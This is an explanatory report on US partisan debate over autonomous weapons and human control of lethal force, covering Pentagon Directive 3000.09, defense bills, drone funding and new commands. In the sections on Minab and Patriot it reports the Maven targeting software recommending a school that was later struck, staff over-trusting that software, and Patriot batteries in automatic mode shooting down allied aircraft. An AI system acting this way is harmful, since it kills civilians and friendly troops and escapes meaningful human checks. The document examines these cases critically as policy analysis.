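# Autonomous weapons: where American political parties agree and divide on human control of lethal force

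## What autonomous weapons are and how human control over them is described

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, can pick out targets and attack them with no further action from anyone. Navies have had a few such weapons for decades, mainly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap drones and better image recognition have made it practical to build weapons that search a wide area for tanks or boats, and politicians now debate a subject that used to concern mainly specialists. In the United States, both parties fund this work, and most politicians say that a person must be responsible for any killing. They disagree about how much control over the weapon that responsibility requires, whether Congress should put that requirement into law, and who may set the limits.

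Suppose an army unit sends a loitering munition to find armoured vehicles behind the enemy's front line. This weapon is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives on its target. An operator watches its video over a radio link and can steer it, approve an attack or call one off. Partway through the flight, enemy jamming cuts the link. The munition still has power, and its software can usually distinguish a tank from a truck.

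In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe the link to an operator as the critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. When the link is cut, they write, most of them "become scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". Engineers can instead build a munition to keep searching without the link and attack what it finds. Much of the policy dispute is about whether they should, and on what conditions.

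### The steps of an attack

Military services divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain. They count the steps differently, but five are enough here: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" can stop one, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither once the weapon is activated.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
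|---|---|---|---|
| Find: detect an object on the ground | Software or operator | Software | Software |
| Identify: classify it as an armoured vehicle | Software or operator | Software, while the operator watches | Software |
| Decide: choose this vehicle as the target | Operator | Software, unless the operator objects | Software |
| Strike: dive and detonate | Munition steers itself | Munition steers itself; operator can abort | Munition steers itself; nobody can abort |
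| Assess: check what it hit | Operator, often with another drone | Operator, often with another drone | Whoever can later observe the site |

The main difference lies at the third step. A person in the loop may have little to do at the others. The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lets software find, track and identify possible targets, rank the targets an operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon in its last seconds without classifying the weapon as autonomous. The operator must still choose the individual target or specific group of targets, but need not be watching when the warhead goes off.

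### Degrees of autonomy

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, even if it guides itself to them. For example, the gunner of a Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, locks it on to a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy fits this definition because it circles over an area until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar, then dives on the source without an operator approving that particular target.

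Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that a person watches and can stop. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself because a crew may have only seconds to react. Sailors can still halt it. The Pentagon asks that operators of such weapons be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", so some damage may occur before they stop it.

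The everyday labels don't exactly match the official categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised weapons with a human on the loop and autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. But in the directive's glossary, supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon. A ban on "autonomous weapons" under that definition would therefore include the Phalanx, which hardly anyone proposes banning.

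Whether the loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on when the jamming starts. If the operator has already selected a vehicle and the munition is homing in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and remains so after losing the link. If the link fails earlier and the munition goes on to choose a vehicle itself, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, and the operator has gone from being on the loop to out of the loop. The same munition can therefore fit either category, and the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on how the military intends to use it as well as on what the hardware can do.

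The munition counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew's orders before launch are specific enough. Under the directive, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or even a particular model of tank. An order to attack any armoured vehicle in the valley is therefore too broad, and a munition that carries it out is autonomous.

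A formation that breaks up is a harder case. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade sending a drone swarm against tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for a mistake. This criticism holds, because the glossary has no rule for how long a group remains the same group. Tan also suggests that the directive leaves very broad categories in some doubt, which seems wrong because the glossary plainly excludes them.

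It is also unclear whether any army has fielded a fully autonomous munition. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements are hard to reconcile, so claims that such weapons are already in routine use deserve some caution.

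Decision-support systems are programs that find, rank or recommend targets for a human, who then orders the attack. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence for targeting. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, the status of an established military program. General-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can also sift large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a mid-2026 article from the Washington news site NOTUS.

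Software of this kind mostly falls outside the directive, which does not cover systems that are not weapons. Bondar and Mande argue that any program able to select and engage targets should count as an autonomous weapon, because the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones at once. Their proposal is consistent with the directive's reasoning, since the official test concerns the human's role in targeting. It would still exclude programs that only make recommendations. The risk with these programs is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, and an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds still formally counts as being in the loop.

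### The rules of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever the category of weapon. Three of its rules matter most for autonomy. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other two rules.

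Some of these rules are harder than others to apply to the jammed munition. Recognising a tank helps with distinction, but a tank whose crew is surrendering is no longer a lawful target and looks much the same from above. If a bus full of people stops beside the tank, proportionality requires someone to judge whether destroying the tank is worth the likely deaths. The commander who launched the munition could only have made that judgment in general terms, from what was known about the area beforehand. Jamming affects precautions most directly, because the operator can no longer call off the dive.

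Legal duties always fall on people, so the Pentagon's directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the law of war. It also calls for weapons designed to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to break off or seek further input from an operator. Time and area affect how the law applies, so a munition that searches one valley for ten minutes raises different legal questions from one that searches a province for a day.

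### What American policy permits

The United States does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using these weapons, and adds that a number of news reports have gotten this wrong. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

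The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires a special senior review for most new autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that this human judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A Defense Department official added to the misunderstanding by telling NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which the directive does not require. Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, but there is no agreement on what that standard means.

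Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Tan reads the directive as implying that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. That may well be true, but the directive is weak evidence for it, since a process for approving such weapons is compatible with any number of approvals. It is easier to establish that the military is moving toward autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that the project's leaders had issued guidance to set it up.

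### Who makes the rules

Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The president can also order them to change it, and did so on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

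Congress acts mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a version and consider amendments in a session called a markup. Each chamber then considers its bill, negotiators agree on a common text, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs or vetoes it. Separate appropriations laws provide the money.

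Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes a 14-hour markup with about 900 amendments, which ended in a 44–12 vote for the bill. Some amendments passed by only 29–27. Amendments that pass in committee may still not become law. A year earlier, the House had included a provision on removing Confederate-linked names from army bases, but the final act left it out.

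The full House passed its fiscal 2027 bill on July 22. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), Republican Roger Wicker and Democrat Jack Reed, released what they called negotiated language. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate each released a version that day, so the text was not yet final law.

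Congress has already used these acts to monitor the directive. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice when officials waive the directive's rules. These provisions all require the Pentagon to share information but do not limit what it may build.

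### What counts as bipartisan

Politicians and reporters use "bipartisan" for several kinds of agreement, and a policy can have one kind without another. The most visible is joint sponsorship, but a single co-sponsor from the other party is enough to earn the label and shows little about how much support the policy has in that party. A 2023 proposal to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons had sponsors from both parties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) names three Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck of Colorado.

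Committee action can be better evidence of agreement between the parties than joint sponsorship. In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Reed and Chris Coons, introduced a bill on military AI and autonomous weapons. The bill had no Republican sponsor, but the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of its language into the committee's draft of the defense act, which takes more commitment than adding a name to a bill. Votes on the whole act are much weaker evidence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also carries the year's intelligence bill, a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act, so a member may vote for it without having a view on autonomous weapons.

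Directive 3000.09 has also lasted across administrations of both parties. The Obama administration issued it in 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) carries an amendment from May 2017, so the first Trump administration kept it in force, and the Biden administration reissued it in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, found that the new version preserved the old definition of an autonomous weapon, because it dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. Some of this continuity may be inertia, since leaving a technical policy alone takes no effort. The revision that President Trump ordered in 2026 is a harder test of whether the policy will last.

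Voters can mostly agree on a question that divides their legislators. How much voters agree also depends heavily on which weapon they have in mind. Someone who approves of a ship's gun firing at a missile may object to a drone that chooses which vehicle to destroy, and a survey that uses only the term "autonomous weapons" cannot separate these two opinions.

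## Why both parties fund autonomous weapons

Supporters believe autonomous weapons could keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links, react faster than people, attack in large numbers at low cost, keep troops away from danger and perhaps strike more accurately. Remotely piloted drones already provide some of these benefits, so the case for letting a weapon choose its own targets depends on how much that adds to each one, which varies considerably.

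### Working through jamming

Pilots steer many of the small attack drones in Ukraine into their targets by watching video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio. Jammers near a valuable vehicle can drown out those signals, and hills or buildings block them as the drone descends, so the pilot often loses the picture just before impact. The usual remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone the rest of the way.

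Bondar gave the best-known figures for this in an earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Self-guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and crews needed one or two drones for a job that had taken eight or nine. Bondar is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, and such figures are field estimates that ultimately come from the people who build and fly the drones, who also want foreign money and customers. The most skilled crews may also have received the new equipment first. Even if the true gain is half as large, it would still interest any army.

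This evidence supports guidance in the last seconds of flight but has little bearing on full autonomy, because a person has already chosen the target vehicle before the software takes over. Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact.

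Full autonomy would help most when a drone loses its link to its operator before anyone has found a target. Reliable data on hit rates is much harder to get for drones that find and choose their own targets than for terminal guidance.

### Speed, numbers, distance and accuracy

Speed is the best argument for letting a weapon fire without human approval, at least in defense. A missile flying just above the waves at 250 metres a second covers five kilometres in 20 seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice it, decide it is hostile and fire early enough to allow a second attempt. Drones create a similar problem on land when many arrive together. One official told the news site DefenseScoop that the United States should learn from Ukraine's "drone-on-drone type warfare" to protect its own forces. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the December 8 defense bill has a section on standards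 for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones.

The argument from speed is weaker for attacks on ground targets. A parked tank will usually still be there after an operator has examined it for half a minute. Some targets, such as a missile launcher that fires and drives off, allow less time, but the weapon must already be nearby to hit them, and an operator with a working link to it may be fast enough.

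One pilot normally flies one drone, so an army that wants a thousand drones in the air at once would need a thousand pilots and enough radio channels for all of them. Software that handles navigation and targeting would let one person supervise a whole swarm. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected such swarms to push people into supervisory roles.

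Hegseth has credited the spread of "low-cost, high-precision strike" to cheap computing, commercial manufacturing and "super intelligence" (Chastain, 2026, *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare*). Commercial parts and factories make a drone cheap whether or not a person flies it, but better guidance makes each hit cheaper. If the success rate rises from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, an army needs on average 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. It could then pay up to five times as much for each drone without spending more per hit.

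The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks" that military operations in 2026 exposed. Members of Congress who worry about low stockpiles have a reason to fund cheap drones, whatever they think of autonomy.

Unmanned weapons keep troops out of danger mainly because nobody is aboard, whether the weapon is autonomous or remote-controlled. Autonomy can add some protection for the crew operating it. A pilot using a direct radio link has to stay within range, and the enemy may trace the transmissions. If the drone needs no pilot after launch, the crew can leave. This helps soldiers near the front much more than it helps crews who already fly large drones by satellite from another continent.

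The claim about accuracy has the least evidence. Software doesn't tire or panic, and an unmanned weapon can hold its fire even when that puts it at risk, because nobody is inside. These are good reasons to think that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. But a hit rate measures only whether a drone reached the object it was aimed at, so a strike on a civilian lorry can count as a hit. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare how often people and software choose the wrong target under similar conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's June draft would create a database of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the data for that comparison.

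### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

The Biden administration announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks wanted the military to rely more on equipment that was "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak reported that the Pentagon aimed to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. A drone that navigates by itself does not necessarily choose its targets. A spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

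Replicator struggled to deliver, which DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) attributes to technical hurdles and procurement problems. A commentary in Defense One (2026) adds that the program had no permanent home or consistent funding, and that members of Congress criticised its stalled progress. The Trump administration dissolved Replicator in late 2025 but kept its purpose and moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

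DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. That comparison probably overstates the growth, because some of the work was presumably funded through other accounts before. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight, and that $53.6 billion would cover all unmanned efforts, including training and sustainment. Adding defenses against drones brings the request to $75 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that DroneXL (2026) summarises.

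None of these totals shows how much would go to weapons that select their own targets. An account for "all unmanned efforts" can pay for remote-controlled aircraft, unarmed boats and spare parts as well as for autonomous munitions. The budget is good evidence that both elected branches want more drones, but it gives little indication of how much autonomy they want those drones to have.

Most of the $54.6 billion also depended on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, so one party can act alone. The Office of Management and Budget requested $1.5 trillion for defense in 2027, including $350 billion in mandatory money that the administration hoped to get through reconciliation. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted flexibility over when to commit the funds and chose this route partly for programs involving "technology that's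 changing quickly."

On July 15, House lawmakers unveiled a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defense. Hadley (2026), in *WORLD*, noted that this was $290 billion below the administration's request. The House Appropriations Committee's ordinary spending bill contains $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defenses against drones. DAWG's $1 billion would be more than four times what it received in 2026 but less than 2% of what the administration requested for it. In September DAWG's director did not know whether the remaining money would come and warned that a lapse could kill the program's "momentum", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026).

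### What Congress has endorsed

In its June 2026 draft, the Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association. The same draft included the Reed-Coons rules on human judgment, combining support for the weapons with support for limits on them. The committee also added more than $1 billion for unmanned systems at sea.

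House members of both parties describe their bill in similar terms. The Republican-led House Armed Services Committee promises in a short summary, *FY27 NDAA*, to accelerate autonomous systems along with quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. The committee's Democrats, in their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, praise "strong bipartisan work" to help the services "innovate and field capabilities faster". The December bill then added sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, test corridors for small drones and army formations built around drones.

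### Two plans for a new command

The Senate committee's draft also provided for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. A combatant command is a headquarters under a four-star officer that directs forces from several services, in one region or for one function. The services normally recruit, train and equip those forces. The new command would be the first since the Pentagon re-established Space Command in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

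Senate staff presented the command as a remedy for Replicator's failure. One staffer told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had been "buying assets" without a coherent way to turn them into trained units that commanders could use. The command would have only limited power to buy equipment, and it would later hand the job of forming and training drone units back to the services. The Arms Control Association describes the draft's instruction as a mandate, while the committee's own summary uses the word "permitting".

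Hegseth announced a more ambitious version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, on September 30, 2026, at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would have "service-like authorities" and "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth had concluded from the war in Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars, and that an army needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Engineers would work directly with the troops using their equipment and change it quickly. Each service would also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

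Project Agincourt, a team, has a year to build the command. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated a larger French army. The team's leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. On November 30 they issued a one-page memo, which Vincent obtained and described two days later. The memo set a December 4 deadline for instructing the forces and for directing the services on careers in robotics. The team was to confer with Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7. The command should reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027.

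A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could presumably assemble much of the organisation that way, but Congress would have less influence over its design. A Republican-led committee and a Republican administration disagree over how much power the command should have, and for how long.

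The start-up money is uncertain too. In *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, Myers (2026) reported in late October that the money was to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt. The Pentagon has also reorganised this work several times. It replaced Replicator with DAWG in 2025, and Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a separate manager for unmanned systems. A fourth arrangement may fix the scattered authority, or the Pentagon may lose another year working out who is in charge.

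### Who objects, and to what

The defense bills have divided the parties more than the drone programs have. The fiscal 2026 act passed the House 312–112 and the Senate 77–20, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 draft 18–9, with more opposition than usual. Democratic senators Tim Kaine and Tammy Duckworth both voted no. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported that Kaine cited the war in Iran, which Congress had not authorized. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee objected to "useless Trump battleships", cuts in domestic programs and the lack of security assistance for Ukraine, among other things.

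Members of both parties have complained about how to pay for the drones. Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, worried in April that a failed reconciliation bill would leave gaps in DAWG's funding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, asked the Air Force secretary whether the services had a backup plan and got no answer. Some Republicans object to the overall cost. NOTUS's *Hegseth Takes His Budget Pitch to Republican Fiscal Hawks* describes members who want politically difficult cuts elsewhere in exchange for new defense spending.

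The Senate Appropriations Committee has made the most detailed case against this kind of one-time funding. The committee wants more money for drones, which are among the priorities for which it recommended about $92 billion above the discretionary request. But it argues that manufacturers will not expand because of one-time payments. It points out that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defense money. Stopgap budgets, which Congress often uses when it misses a deadline, do not extend programs funded this way.

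Many of the critics want the Pentagon to move faster. Members of Congress criticised Replicator for delivering too little, and according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, lawmakers worry that the Pentagon isn't using the flexible powers they already gave it. The risk of waste has received less attention than it probably deserves. Officials have been "tight-lipped" about DAWG's progress and functions, according to DefenseScoop, so Congress has had little public evidence to judge whether the group could spend $54.6 billion well.

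### The argument from Chinese and Russian programs

Politicians of both parties also justify the spending by pointing to foreign rivals. A Democratic administration started Replicator in response to China. In its 2026 summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee calls China, Russia, Iran and North Korea an "axis of aggressors" and describes the current environment as the most dangerous since the Second World War.

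The public evidence about these rivals is uneven. Russia has used its V2U drone in Ukraine, though accounts differ on how autonomous it is. China makes small drones in enormous numbers, and its military theorists write about a coming age of "intelligentized" warfare. This is evidence of ambition and industrial capacity, but weaker evidence that Chinese forces have fielded weapons that choose their own targets. Neither country had signed the American-led pledge on responsible military use of AI when Bajak wrote in November 2023.

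The argument from rivalry assumes that a war with China would involve heavy jamming and large numbers of drones. If Chinese weapons could keep fighting without a radio link and American ones could not, the United States might lose battles it would otherwise win. American restraint would not oblige China to hold back. This is a serious argument for developing the technology, and it holds even if China is not already ahead, because weapons take years to develop.

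The reasons for funding autonomous weapons do not justify weaker U.S. safeguards. A weapon that mistakes a decoy for a tank, or attacks friendly troops, gives its owner no advantage. Realistic testing is also more valuable against a capable enemy, who will look for ways to deceive the software. The Senate committee's draft reflected this reasoning. It called for expanding the technology but also required tests "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association. The administration, meanwhile, proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee those tests.

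Some safeguards can put troops at a disadvantage, however. Tests take time, and a long review could leave troops with software that the enemy has already learned to defeat. Requiring every weapon to keep a live link to its operator would remove the main benefit of autonomy when communications are jammed. How much rivalry should count therefore depends on the safeguard. It is a strong reason not to require a person's approval for each shot at an incoming missile, but it does little to justify skipping checks on whether a munition can tell a tank from a bus.

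## The risks each political camp stresses

American critics of autonomous weapons worry about several dangers, some of which also apply to weapons under human control. Republican defense leaders mostly fear that American forces will get the technology too late. Democrats on the armed services committees talk more about civilians and the law of war, while religious groups and Vice President JD Vance object to a machine deciding to kill.

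### Mistaking civilians for targets

Targeting software classifies an object by comparing sensor data with patterns learned from earlier examples, and it can misidentify the object when the scene differs from those examples. A truck carrying pipes may look like a rocket launcher from above. People make such mistakes too, but a thousand drones running the same software will probably share the same flaw, which could cause many wrongful attacks before anyone notices.

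In a June 2026 letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups warned about "failures that surface only in real-world conditions". Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that two of the three signers had held senior defense posts, Brad Carson as the Army's general counsel and Mark Beall as the Pentagon's director of AI policy. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, makes the case in legal terms, describing her bill on human oversight as "upholding our commitments to international humanitarian law and ethics", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*.

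Asked about a strike on an Iranian school, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that American forces "never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That statement is about intent and doesn't address the risk of attacking civilians by mistake.

Better software might reduce such mistakes, but there is little evidence that it has done so yet. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the military introduced the software, and Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced the harm. The rise doesn't show that AI caused the harm, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

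### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians there, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

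In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and that the attack was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). As of late November, the Pentagon had yet to release its own findings (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The public account of the cause therefore depends on outside investigators and officials who spoke to reporters.

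The problem seems to have begun with outdated intelligence. The school stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but used a digital tool that was not linked to the military's official target database. The investigation also found that other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

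Evidence that AI had played a part took longer to emerge. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also cited sources who blamed the people compiling target lists. In October, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, had recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' summary in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

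These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, Maven apparently passed it on as a recommendation, and the staff who should have caught the error did not. A person probably still made the final decision, as David Petraeus, a retired general who led Central Command, believes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

On this evidence, Minab was a failure of human intelligence work that a decision-support system probably made worse. It was not a failure of an autonomous weapon, which would have had to choose the wrong target itself after launch, because the missiles seem to have gone where people sent them. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributed the attack to highly accurate guided munitions rather than stray ones. Neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a rule merely requiring human approval would have prevented the strike.

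More time might have helped. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure doesn't show how long each review took, because many people worked at once and had prepared much of the list in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small". Short reviews make automation bias more likely. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

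More software might also have helped. Albergotti notes that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A program could run that search for every target on a list. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Minab is therefore poor evidence for keeping AI out of targeting altogether, though it suggests that militaries using AI to produce targets faster should also check them better.

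Democrats have led the demands for answers about the strike. In March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon. The House members asked in their letter whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In October, Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat and former Army Ranger, asked Hegseth when the findings would be released. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections.

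### Attacks on friendly forces

The best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon killed allied aircrew. Patriot is an American air-defense system that can fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles either with its crew's approval or automatically while the crew watches. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

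On April 2 another battery's system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had told the battery to ready its launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready, though nobody had ordered a shot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

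A firm requirement for human approval might have saved the Navy pilot, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because a person approved that attack. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator control. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war, and slower procedures might have let some through.

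Friendly fire especially concerns veterans and military professionals. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti that staff could come to rely too much on the software's output and cut short their own checks. Republican defense leaders can raise this risk without questioning the weapons themselves, because nobody wants a weapon that shoots down its own side's aircraft. Concern about friendly fire probably helps explain why a Republican-led Senate committee wrote tougher testing into its draft defense bill.

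### Unintended escalation

Suppose American and Chinese drone boats are patrolling near each other during a crisis. One boat mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and fires, and the other side's boats fire back within seconds. By the time either government learns what happened, dozens of boats may be fighting. Neither side can rule this out by testing, because neither has access to the other's software.

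The June letter to the armed services committees warned of "uncontrolled escalation as adversaries develop their own autonomous systems". Its three signers include Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist, and Carson, a former Democratic congressman, so the concern isn't confined to one party. Members of both parties have also worried about escalation to nuclear war.

The evidence is thin, because nobody has yet documented a war that started this way. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. But a wargame's results depend heavily on its designers' assumptions.

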